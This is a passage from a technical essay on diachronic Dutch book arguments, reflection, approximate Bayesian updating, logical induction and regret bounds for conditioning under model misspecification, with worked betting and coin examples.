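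Briggs tries to keep Lewis's argument without van Fraassen's. She holds that an agent should obey reflection only if she is certain that she will condition on true evidence. Otherwise, violating it may show self-doubt rather than incoherence. To tell the two apart, Briggs asks whether the bets the agent actually accepts would lose in every world she can suppose to be actual, given her evidence. If the drinker stays sober, she has accepted only the first bet, which would have paid 2 in a world where she was drunk and unable to drive, so she passes the test. The agent who images fails because, once she has heard "same", she can suppose only worlds where the witness said "same", and her bets lose £0.40 in all of them.

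Mahtani shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the test becomes too strict once the agent knows her own later credences. Suppose that at dinner you suspect you may later forget eating spaghetti and fall back on a credence of 0.1 that you ate it, since that is how often you eat it. You violate reflection, but Briggs would still count you as coherent. Now add that you will know tomorrow whether your credence is 0.1, perhaps because someone will offer you a bet. Because that knowledge is part of your evidence, you can no longer suppose a world where your credence is different, and the test classifies you as incoherent, even though knowing your own credence can hardly have made you so.

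Briggs accepted this verdict in correspondence, arguing that a coherent agent must be certain that she will condition. Mahtani answers with the example of a spectator at a chess game who hears from a master that one player can force mate in two moves. The spectator correctly works out which player it is, but isn't quite sure of her reasoning. Calling her incoherent seems unreasonable, and the same objection applies to any agent who knows that she may miscalculate. The published version, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), concludes that we should reject all arguments of this type, including Lewis's.

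Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* instead distinguishes the bookmakers by what they must know. Van Fraassen's bookmaker must know the agent's later credences infallibly. If he mistakenly thinks that the drinker is sober, he never offers the second bet, and she may win 2. Lewis's bookmaker must know the agent's update rule, but he can respond to the witness's report instead of the agent's state of mind. Rescorla proves that, without infallible access, a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from an agent who violates reflection if she conditions and obeys the probability axioms, but he can if she follows any other update rule. This gives the right result for both the drinker and the agent who images.

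### When nobody can list the evidence

In Jeffrey's *radical probabilism*, learning need not make anything certain, and an agent may be unable to say in advance what she might experience. A bookmaker then has no proposition E on which to base a refundable ticket. But if he can observe her credences, he can still bet on how they will change.

Suppose her credence in a match is 0.5, and she expects a glimpse to change it to 0.7 or 0.4 with equal probability, so her expected future credence is 0.55. The bookmaker buys a ticket on a match from her for £0.50 and will sell it back at her new price, so she will lose £0.20 or gain £0.10. He adds a side bet that she considers fair, in which she wins £0.15 if her credence rises and loses £0.15 if it falls. She then loses £0.05 either way. If the two possible values were 0.7 and 0.3, and she trusted each of them as reflection requires, he could not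 guarantee a profit.

The martingale property still holds in this setting, but the agent need not condition, because she can move to 0.7 without having any E such that P(match|E) = 0.7. If she also becomes certain of one cell of a partition, she must condition, by van Fraassen's converse from the first section.

Radical probabilism allows for learning by thinking. Maher imagines someone who has no idea what the square root of 289 is but expects to settle on a number if she thinks for long enough. If she trusts the credences she would end up with, he counts the change as learning, even though she gets no new empirical evidence. He proposes that, in general, an agent regards a possible change in her credences as learning exactly when it satisfies reflection. The rule "obey reflection when you learn" is then empty, because nobody could break it, but an agent can still use reflection to test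 her own methods. The drinker, for example, can predict how her opinion will change and knows that she won't have learned anything about driving.

Agents who pass the test keep many of the advantages of conditioning. Maher lists reflection among the conditions that together ensure free information never lowers the expected utility of later choices. *The structure of radical probabilism* (1996) derives the value of knowledge and the long-run convergence of credences from the requirement that a bookmaker cannot exploit the agent over time. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* gives a second justification for reflection principles, based on minimising expected inaccuracy.

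### The four rules

We again assume that the bookmaker knows the agent's plan, and that what the agent learns is true and is one of a list of mutually exclusive alternatives.

Jeffrey's rule is safe if all her possible experiences concern the same partition and she expects her new credences in its cells to average to her present ones. Both conditions hold if, for example, her credence in "same" is now 0.5 and a muffled word is equally likely to move it to 0.8 or 0.2.

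Minimum relative entropy updating is equally safe when it reduces to Jeffrey's rule, but often isn't otherwise. In the earlier example of an observer who sends one of two messages, the bookmaker buys a ticket on the witness being right from the agent for £0.90 and sells it back for about £0.92 after either message. A bookmaker can profit from Judy Benjamin in the same way if she knows that the officer will report odds of either 3:1 or 1:3, because both reports raise her credence in Blue.

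Lewis's bets show that a bookmaker can profit from an agent who responds to an honest witness by imaging. The bookmaker cannot profit in the prankster's case, where imaging agrees with conditioning on what the agent has found out.

A variational update is safe when its family contains the exact posterior. The mean-field family doesn't, and after either report its best approximation lowers the credence that the witness was right from 0.9 to 0.625. An agent who treats the coins as independent might avoid the resulting loss by never quoting a price on how they are related, but she can also lose on a single coin. Suppose she always starts from a guess of 0.6 for heads on Y and adjusts X first. After "same" she favours heads for both coins, and after "different" she favours tails for X and heads for Y. Either way, her credence in heads on Y rises to 0.75, so the bookmaker can buy a ticket on it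 from her for £0.50 before the report and sell it back for £0.75 afterwards.

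## How much can approximate updating lose?

Lewis's argument divides agents into those who condition and those who can be made to lose for certain by a bookmaker. Someone who abandons her prior once in her life, after a huge surprise, is in the same class as someone who misjudges every report. A limited agent can't always condition, so the size of the sure loss matters more to her than whether one is possible.

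### Rare departures

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studied an agent who conditions nearly all the time. The agent starts with a provisional model and breaks Bayes' rule by replacing it if the data look too strange, which Weinstein calls a paradigm shift. Suppose the agent believes that a coin is fair and then sees 100 heads in a row. Under conditioning, she must still give the next toss even odds. She could have started with a broader prior that allows for biased coins, but that prior would still leave out a coin that strictly alternates, and nobody can list every such pattern in advance.

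The agent who gave zero credence to the witness being bribed has the same problem, since no run of "same" reports can reduce her trust in the witness. Suppose she decides to drop her model of the witness if the first ten reports are all "same". Under her prior, the probability of ten such reports is 2^(−10), or about 0.001.

Let α be the prior probability that she ever reaches a paradigm shift, and let M be the most that her bets after a shift, taken together, can win or lose. Weinstein proved that no bookmaker can take more than αM from her for certain:

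1. Any bet she accepts before a shift has an expected profit of at least zero by her prior, because she has conditioned up to that point.
2. Bets she accepts after a shift cost her nothing in worlds where no shift happens. By her prior, their expected loss is therefore at most αM.
3. So the expected loss on all the bets is at most αM, and a loss that occurs in every world cannot be larger than the expected loss.

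If α is 5% and she never risks more than $100 after a shift, the sure loss is at most $5. With the ten-report rule and the same limit, it is at most about 10 cents. She can enforce such a limit because she knows when she has changed her model.

Keeping α small is harder, because she can't foresee every surprise that might change her mind. Weinstein suggests that she keep a running total. Whenever she thinks of an alternative model, she specifies which future data would make her adopt it, and adds the probability of those data, given what she has seen so far, to the total. If the total can't exceed 5% under any course of events, α is at most 5%. She has to specify the data before she sees them, because any long series of reports is improbable in hindsight, and an agent who can always find a reason to change her model afterwards has an α of 1.

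### Small departures at every step

An agent who uses variational updates also has an α of 1, because she departs from Bayes' rule after every report. Weinstein's bound is then trivial, since it only limits her loss to what she stakes.

A small change to his proof gives a more useful bound. The derivation is new here and does not come from his paper. Let Pᵢ be the exact posterior after evidence Eᵢ, Qᵢ the credences the agent uses instead, and TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) the total variation distance between them. Let R be the range of her later bets, meaning the gap between their best and worst combined results. If her earlier prices are coherent, her earlier bets have an expected profit of at least zero by her prior. She accepts the later bets because their expected profit is at least zero by Qᵢ. Replacing Qᵢ with Pᵢ changes that expectation by at most R × TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), so this is also the largest expected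 loss by the exact posterior. Averaging over the possible evidence gives

sure loss ≤ R × Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ).

The sum is the expected distance between the credences she will use and the exact ones. If she updates and bets many times, the bounds add up, so a thousand rounds of £1 bets at an expected distance of 0.01 could cost her up to £10.

Bets on the coins can reach the bound. After "same", the mean-field answer that favours heads gives two tails a credence of 0.0625, while the exact posterior gives it 0.45. No event has a larger error, so the distance is 0.3875. If the agent favours tails for X and heads for Y after "different", she makes the same error about "X heads, Y tails". Before the report, the bookmaker sells her two tickets, each paying £1 if it wins. One is on two tails and is refunded after "different", and the other is on "X heads, Y tails" and is refunded after "same".

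| | After "same" | After "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −£0.90 | −£0.90 |
| Refund on one of them | +£0.45 | +£0.45 |
| Sale of the other back to the bookmaker | +£0.0625 | +£0.0625 |
| Total | −£0.3875 | −£0.3875 |

She would have lost only £0.275 with similar tickets on whether the coins match. The distance only needs to cover the propositions she bets on after the evidence. If she bets on coin Y alone, the distance is 0.25, which equals the £0.25 she lost earlier on a ticket for heads on Y.

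Pinsker's inequality connects this bound to relative entropy, the quantity that a variational update minimises. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so a small variational gap guarantees a small loss. Because of the square root, however, the gap must be 100 times smaller to make the cap on the loss 10 times smaller. A gap of 0.02 caps the loss at 10p per £1 of range, and a cap of 1p requires a gap of 0.0002. In the coin example, the gap of 0.498 caps the distance at 0.499, well above its true value. The agent also usually can't tell how large her gap is.

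Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out a fast method whose error stays below ½ on every network and for all evidence, but the bound on sure loss depends on an average over the possible evidence. An agent can therefore be badly wrong after something very improbable, such as the bell that almost never rings, and add almost nothing to her sure loss. If her evidence is always detailed, however, every possible body of evidence is improbable, and the errors add up.

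### Incoherence at a single time

The agent could avoid the bets in the table by also using her approximation to price the refundable tickets. If she prices the ticket on two tails at £0.0625 both before and after the report, the bookmaker has no change in price to exploit.

But then her prices conflict before any report arrives. Under her prior, an ordinary ticket on "two tails and a report of 'same'" is worth £0.225, and so is one on "X heads, Y tails and a report of 'different'". The bookmaker sells her both and buys the two refundable tickets from her for £0.0625 each. All the trades now take place at once, and she loses £0.3875 whatever the witness says. To remove the conflict, she would have to change her prior to the average of the two approximations, which would make her 75% confident of heads on Y before hearing any report.

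In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) use the same correspondence between plans and refundable bets to extend conditioning to agents whose credences are already incoherent. They measure incoherence by the smallest sum of absolute changes (the Manhattan distance) that would make the agent's credences coherent.

Suppose an agent estimates four probabilities separately, perhaps by sampling, and the results don't fit together:

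| | Exact value | Her estimate | Nearest coherent credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, "same" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No match, "same" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Same" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| "Different" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Her degree of incoherence is 0.05. A bookmaker can sell her tickets on "same" and on "different" for £1.05 in total and pay out only £1. No other set of bets guarantees him more, because the Manhattan distance always equals the greatest sure loss when no single bet has a stake above £1. The £1 limit applies to each bet separately, so an agent with many faulty credences can lose far more than £1.

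A plan for updating can add to this loss but never reduce it. De Bona and Staffel propose *tolerant conditionalization*, which requires that the plan add nothing to the loss. The agent can satisfy it by conditioning the nearest coherent credences instead of her own. On hearing "same", the agent in the table should therefore set her credence in a match to 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Conditioning her own credences would give 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73, and raise her greatest sure loss from £0.05 to about £0.086.

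Incoherent credences are often equally close to several sets of coherent ones. In De Bona and Staffel's main example, two people have a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. On learning B, they can adopt any credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 without increasing their sure loss. One of them plans to move to 0.3 instead, which raises the sure loss from 0.10 to 0.23.

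The choice of distance can also change the recommended update. An agent who measures accuracy by the Brier score should use Euclidean distance. De Bona and Staffel prove that some plan satisfies both versions if the initial credences concern only the cells of a partition.

They do not regard tolerant conditionalization as a strict requirement. If the agent in the table remembers that the witness is right 90% of the time, she should correct her estimates and move to 0.9. The rule also does not save computation. A credence of 1 in a logical formula is coherent only if the formula has a solution, so even checking whether credences are coherent is NP-hard.

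Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, finds the argument from betting losses compelling but denies that less incoherence makes an agent more rational. He imagines two agents with opinions about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. A's credences follow the curve 1/(1 − θ) and B's follow 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The area under each curve should be 1. The agents toss the coin once and multiply their credences by the likelihood of the result, without rescaling:

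| Area under the curve | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

B starts out less incoherent than A and stays that way if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and B is the more incoherent of the two, though both updated in the same way and neither controlled the coin. Babic thinks that who counts as more rational should not depend on luck.

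The reversal depends on leaving out the rescaling step, which would make B coherent after either result. Babic replies that rescaling erases what the measure is supposed to grade, and that A's initial credences cannot be rescaled, although statisticians often use priors with an infinite total. His example is a good reason not to rank people by how incoherent they are after such updates, but it does not count against choosing plans by the sure loss they add. Agents who follow tolerant conditionalization end up coherent anyway.

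### Losses that neither side can foresee

All these bounds assume a bookmaker who sees every logical connection between the bets. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to "the coins match" and 0.3 to the formula "(X or not Y) and (not X or Y)", because she hasn't worked out that they are equivalent. A bookmaker who knows they are equivalent can sell her a £1 ticket on a match for £0.50, buy one on the formula from her for £0.30, and make £0.20 for certain. But this bookmaker violates Lewis's requirement that bookmakers know no more than the agent.

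Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply with the standard theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's remedy. A world is *personally possible* for an agent if she hasn't yet ruled it out by experience, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. Bets show that she is irrational only if she would lose money on them in every personally possible world. For the agent above, these include worlds where the coins match but the formula is false, and in those worlds the two trades would make her £0.80. If the bookmaker hasn't done the logic either, neither of them can foresee that he will profit.

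On this view, an agent avoids irrational losses exactly when her credences are a weighted average of the truth values in her personally possible worlds. She can have this protection from the start, but at first it constrains her credences very little. If she sees no connections between three sentences, she may give them any credences, even when one is the disjunction of the other two.

The requirement then becomes stricter as reasoning rules out worlds. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone has a credence of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and is filling in a truth table to find out whether A and B are both true. Her credences fit weights of 2/12 for "both", 1/12 for "A alone", 6/12 for "B alone" and 3/12 for "neither". If she finds that A and B are not both true, she drops the first weight and rescales the rest, which gives 1/10 for A, 3/5 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". Pettigrew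 calls this *superconditioning*. Unlike ordinary conditioning, it doesn't require her to have an earlier credence in the fact she learns. He proves that any other plan exposes her to a set of bets that lose money in all her personally possible worlds.

Pettigrew argues that an agent should do any reasoning whose expected benefit to her later choices outweighs the time and effort it takes. He is replying to the objection that the theory rewards laziness, since an agent who never reasons can't be faulted. An ideal agent must know all of logic, because reasoning takes her no time or effort, but the theory excuses other agents for not knowing what would take them too much time or effort to work out.

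### A market that no fast trader can beat

Personal possibility doesn't explain what counts as a good guess about a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a partial answer by limiting the bookmaker's computing power instead of his knowledge.

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner publishes new prices every day. A slow process, such as a database of checked proofs, publishes theorems over time. Traders choose what to buy and sell based on the prices, using strategies that can be computed on day n in time polynomial in n. On any day, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its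 possible losses stay within a fixed amount. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays below 9 cents for large n. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, about one in ten of the shares will pay out. A trader that keeps buying, while limiting how much it has at risk at any time, makes more than a cent per share on average, so its profit grows without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits.

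Prices that respond to trades can lead to paradox. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would want to trade at every price. The definition avoids this by requiring trades to change continuously with prices, so that at some price between buying and selling the trader does neither. With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the conference version of the work, notes that the choice of polynomial time is convenient but not crucial.

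In the limit, a logical inductor's credences obey the laws of probability. It also comes to trust its future credences more than its current ones, and its current credence in a claim approaches the credence it expects to have later. An agent that cannot condition exactly can therefore still recover the martingale property if it can wait long enough.

The weak point is how long convergence takes. The criterion doesn't specify how much profit a trader can make before it stops winning. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds, so the first million days of prices could be nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation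 a reasoner will need for various tasks.

### Learning to turn bad bets down

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't decide what to do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. In each round, their agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives a reward. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

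- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests grows without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a fixed payment x and the value of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises x. The payment always yields x, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, taking the digit yields more than promised on average, so the estimates must also approach at least ½. To earn what it estimates, the agent must learn to take the digit when x is below ½ and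 the payment when x is above ½.

The protection against bookmakers works in the same way. If some option guarantees a reward that the agent can efficiently identify, a hypothesis that recommends the option and predicts exactly that reward never fails a test. In the long run, the agent's average reward must therefore be at least as high as the guaranteed one. Turning down a bookmaker's offers guarantees breaking even, so the agent's average loss per round can't stay above zero.

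Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than it owns, so one that keeps bidding more than it earns runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but never stops, so the agent never rules one out for good. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its slowest hypothesis, but if the hypotheses include everything computable within some time limit, the agent must exceed that limit, except in trivial cases.

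This guarantee also holds only in the limit, and it is weaker than the one for logical inductors in another way. A trader's total profit from a logical inductor is bounded, though nobody can say in advance by how much, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues bound only the average loss per round. An agent that lost £1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would be £1,000 down after a million rounds and would keep losing, but its average loss would still go to zero.

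## How well does conditioning predict when no hypothesis is true?

A logical inductor is safe from fast traders only in the limit, but an agent who conditions on a fixed list of hypotheses has a guarantee about how well she predicts from the first observation onwards. The guarantee has a known size and holds even if every hypothesis on her list is false.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online prediction. In each round, a forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome, sees what happens and incurs a loss. The theory assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so an opponent who knows her method may choose them to make her do badly. As Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, without a probabilistic model there is no expected loss to minimise. The theory instead uses regret, which is her total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in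 hindsight.

### A bound in three lines

Suppose hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ and gives probability Pᵢ to a sequence of outcomes x₁, …, x_T. The agent conditions after every outcome, and she predicts with the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by her current credences. Her successive predictions multiply to the probability that she gave the whole sequence at the start:

P(x₁) × P(x₂|x₁) × … × P(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1}) = P(x₁, …, x_T)

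= Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(x₁, …, x_T)

≥ wᵢ Pᵢ(x₁, …, x_T).

Taking the negative logarithm of both ends turns the products into total log losses, so the agent's total is at most hypothesis i's total plus ln(1/wᵢ).

Suppose there are ten pairs of coins, and each of 1,024 hypotheses specifies which pairs match. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the agent's total log loss never exceeds that of the best hypothesis by more than ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After 10,000 reports from the witness, the bound is 0.0007 nats per report, even if the witness has been lying throughout.

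No method can guarantee a regret below 6.93 nats for every set of 1,024 hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a different sequence of ten coin tosses. Any forecaster must give at least one of those sequences a probability of 1/1,024 or less. If that sequence occurs, her loss is at least 6.93 nats, while the hypothesis that predicted it has zero loss. 6.93 nats is ten bits, the number of binary digits needed to name one of 1,024 hypotheses. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) relates regret under log loss to the redundancy of data-compression codes in the same way.

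### Other kinds of loss

An agent who cares about something other than log loss, such as how often she guesses wrong, can use the rule of *exponential weights*. After each round, she multiplies each hypothesis's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and rescales the weights, where η is the learning rate. If the loss is log loss and η = 1, the factor is the likelihood, so the rule is ordinary conditioning. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues note that researchers in online learning have studied exponential weights under several names, including "weighted majority".

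The earlier account of conditioning as minimisation carries over too. With exp(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood, the new weights are the distribution Q that minimises

η Σᵢ Q(i) lossᵢ + D(Q‖old weights).

A high learning rate favours whatever did well in the last round, and a low one keeps the weights near their old values.

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and in each round the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the weights and follows it. Her expected loss in that round is the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses. Let L be the total of these expected losses, and Lᵢ the total loss of hypothesis i. To bound the difference between L and Lᵢ, let W be the sum of the N hypotheses' prior weights, each multiplied by exp(−ηLᵢ).

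1. In each round, ln W changes by the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this is at most −η times her expected loss plus η²/8. After T rounds, ln W is therefore at most −ηL + η²T/8.
2. W is at least as large as hypothesis i's own term, so with equal prior weights ln W is at least −ln N − ηLᵢ.
3. Together these give L − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

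The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With 1,024 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186.

The regret per round still goes to zero, but the total regret can grow without limit, whereas with log loss it stays below 6.93. The difference comes from step 1. When an agent conditions, ln W falls in each round by exactly her log loss, with no extra η²/8 term. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, explain that a constant bound is available for any loss with enough curvature, but that no bound for bounded losses in general grows more slowly than √T.

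No method can guarantee a regret much below the bound of 186, because a hypothesis can predict well by luck. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses and the 1,024 hypotheses are lists of random guesses. Any forecaster will average 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 tosses, but the luckiest list will make about 160 fewer.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

When a hypothesis has a continuous parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads, each exact value usually has a prior probability of zero, so ln(1/wᵢ) is infinite. Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, avoid this by comparing the agent with a distribution Q over parameter values instead of a single value. For any Q, her total log loss is at most the variational cost of Q, which is the average total loss under Q plus D(Q‖prior). Concentrating Q more narrowly around the best value θ brings its average loss closer to that of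 θ but increases D(Q‖prior). The variance that minimizes the sum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Their main result covers linear and logistic regression, among other models. With n parameters, each with an independent normal prior of mean 0 and variance ν², the regret against any θ is at most

‖θ‖²/(2ν²) + (n/2) ln(1 + Tcν²/n).

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, c is an upper limit on the curvature of the log loss, and each round's inputs form a vector of length at most 1. If there are ten parameters, ν and c are both 1, and the best θ has length 1, the bound is 35 nats after 10,000 rounds and 58 nats after a million. Kakade and Ng prove a matching lower bound for linear regression, so no other forecaster has a better worst case on that problem.

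The ‖θ‖² term is the penalty for a bad prior. If the best θ had length 100, the term would add 5,000 nats. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, show that an agent who also puts a prior on ν² is more robust to a bad prior. They think regret guarantees suit the way people use such models, because modellers typically don't believe that their models describe the process that generated the data.

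### What low regret leaves open

When no hypothesis is true, even the best one may predict very badly. Suppose an agent's only hypotheses are that two coins match and that they don't, and it learns about them from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The witness says "same" 5,000 times. Then someone turns over one coin, and the witness says "different" 5,000 times. Each hypothesis gives a probability of only 10% to each report in one half of the sequence.

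| Forecaster | Total log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 12,040 |
| Either hypothesis | 12,040 |
| Probability ½ every time | 6,931 |
| Switches from "match" to "no match" halfway | 1,054 |

The agent has no regret, but she would have done far better by ignoring the witness. Halfway through, she was so sure of a match that it took all the remaining reports to bring her back to even odds.

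Jun and Ohn describe a remedy called *fixed share*. After each round, the agent takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among the hypotheses, so that none becomes too unlikely to recover. With a fraction of 1/10,000, her total loss in this example would be within about 11 nats of the switching forecaster's 1,054. She is still conditioning, but her hypotheses now allow that someone may turn a coin over between any two reports.

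Low regret also doesn't make the agent's beliefs true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example of *misspecification*, the case where none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten. Her odds are then at least a million to one in favour of one of two equally bad hypotheses, although her regret is still at most ln 2.

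More data would help if the coin's chance of heads were 0.6, because 0.8 is then closer to the truth in relative entropy. Even after 50 tosses, though, she would still have about a 10% chance of not favouring 0.8. In well-behaved models, the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the least relative entropy from the truth to it (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). But the spread of the posterior is generally wrong, so the agent misjudges how far her estimate may be from even that hypothesis. More data makes the prior matter less, but it doesn't generally fix misspecification.

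### Good predictions from bad hypotheses

The posterior can also favour bad hypotheses when a much better one is on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data by flipping a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is pure noise around zero. If it lands tails, X and Y are both zero. The agent's hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, with normally distributed noise that has the same variance at every X.

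The last assumption is false, because there is no noise at the tails points. But the right curve, a flat line at zero, is on the list with a substantial prior probability, and the tails points lie exactly on it, so they should be harmless. Instead, conditioning moved the agent towards complicated curves that fitted the noise.

In a similar experiment with 50 separate inputs, only four of which mattered, her squared error was about three times the lowest achievable until she had seen about 100 data points. She took longer to recover with 100 inputs. When the noise really was equal everywhere, her predictions were excellent with either number of inputs.

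Her total log loss was good all along, as the regret bound requires. For the first hundred or so data points, it was even lower than that of the best single hypothesis, which Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. In the polynomial case, this can happen because the complicated curves nearly agree at X = 0 but disagree elsewhere. Averaging their predictions therefore gives a confident and correct prediction at X = 0, where half of the data points lie. No single hypothesis can do this, because each assumes equal noise everywhere. That confidence lowers her log loss, but her squared error depends only on the average curve, which is wrong away from zero.

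This can happen only if a mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis on the list. The fair coin is an example, because an even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gives heads the correct probability of 0.5. If the agent's model and prior were right, the chance that her mixed predictions would beat the true hypothesis by at least K nats at a given time would be at most e^(−K). In one of the simulations, the lead over the best hypothesis reached about 30 nats after about 90 data points. A lead anywhere near that large is strong evidence that the agent's hypotheses are wrong.

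### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's fix is a *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1. This is equivalent to using exponential weights with log loss and learning rate η.

This helps when the data contain repeats. Suppose the agent treats ten reports of "same" as independent when they are all recordings of one report. Conditioning gives odds of 9^10, about 3.5 billion to one, for a match. With η = 0.1 she gets the correct odds, 9:1.

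In the regression problem, the argument is less direct. It uses a new list with one entry for each hypothesis. Each entry is the true distribution of the data multiplied by the η-th power of the ratio of that hypothesis's likelihood to the best hypothesis's likelihood. If η is small enough, each entry's total probability is at most 1, and any missing probability can be assigned to an outcome that never occurs. The best hypothesis's entry is the true distribution, because its ratio is 1. Conditioning with the new list gives exactly the tempered posterior for the old one, because the unknown true distribution cancels out. The agent therefore gets the benefits of a correct model without knowing what it is, although she learns more slowly, by a factor of roughly 1/η.

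She still has to choose the learning rate η. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, runs through the data with each of several learning rates. At every step, it computes the agent's expected log loss if she predicted with a single hypothesis drawn from her tempered posterior. It then selects the learning rate with the lowest total loss. Using the log loss of the mixed predictions instead would reward hypercompression and tend to select a value near 1. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose about 0.4, and its predictions were very good. In the main experiments, it did slightly worse than conditioning when the model was correct and much better when the model was wrong.

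Jun and Ohn would use several learning rates at once and weight them by their past performance. If the agent scores K learning rates by the log loss of their mixed predictions, the extra regret is at most of order ln K. SafeBayes avoids that score and uses average loss instead, which raises the extra regret to order √(T ln K) when losses are bounded.

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data "evilly", and that they showed the failure by simulation and did not prove that it would last forever with infinitely many models. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that such a failure can last forever in a more artificial classification problem. De Heide has since found real data sets on which SafeBayes does substantially better than conditioning. But Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplementary material that tempering cannot handle some kinds of misspecification.

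The learning rate also matters less once the agent has plenty of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that if the tempered posteriors concentrate around a single hypothesis, every learning rate in a fixed positive range leads to almost the same predictions. This is consistent with the regression experiments, where the trouble arose because the posterior had not concentrated. But when the predictions are so similar, it is hard to choose a learning rate by predictive performance. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) finds that another proposed method, checking whether the observed data look typical of the model's predictions, cannot distinguish between learning rates at all in a standard regression model. Jewson lists methods that instead aim for the right amount of uncertainty, but in general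 no single learning rate achieves this for every parameter.

Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary conditioning is fine for an agent who cares only about log loss. They say tempering is for agents who want something else from their beliefs, such as low squared error or a correct idea of how accurate they are.

### Regret and the bookmaker

Lewis's betting argument concerns how an agent's prices relate to her own earlier prices, while regret measures how her predictions did against those of rival forecasters on the sequence that actually occurred. She can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

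Suppose she is certain from the start that the coins match, and conditions on every report. No bookmaker who knows only what she knows can guarantee a profit from her. But if the witness says "different" 100 times, she loses 230 nats and the hypothesis "no match" loses 10.5. Her regret against that hypothesis is about 220 nats, and each further report of "different" adds another 2.2. The bound ln(1/wᵢ) doesn't limit this regret because she gave "no match" a prior weight of zero.

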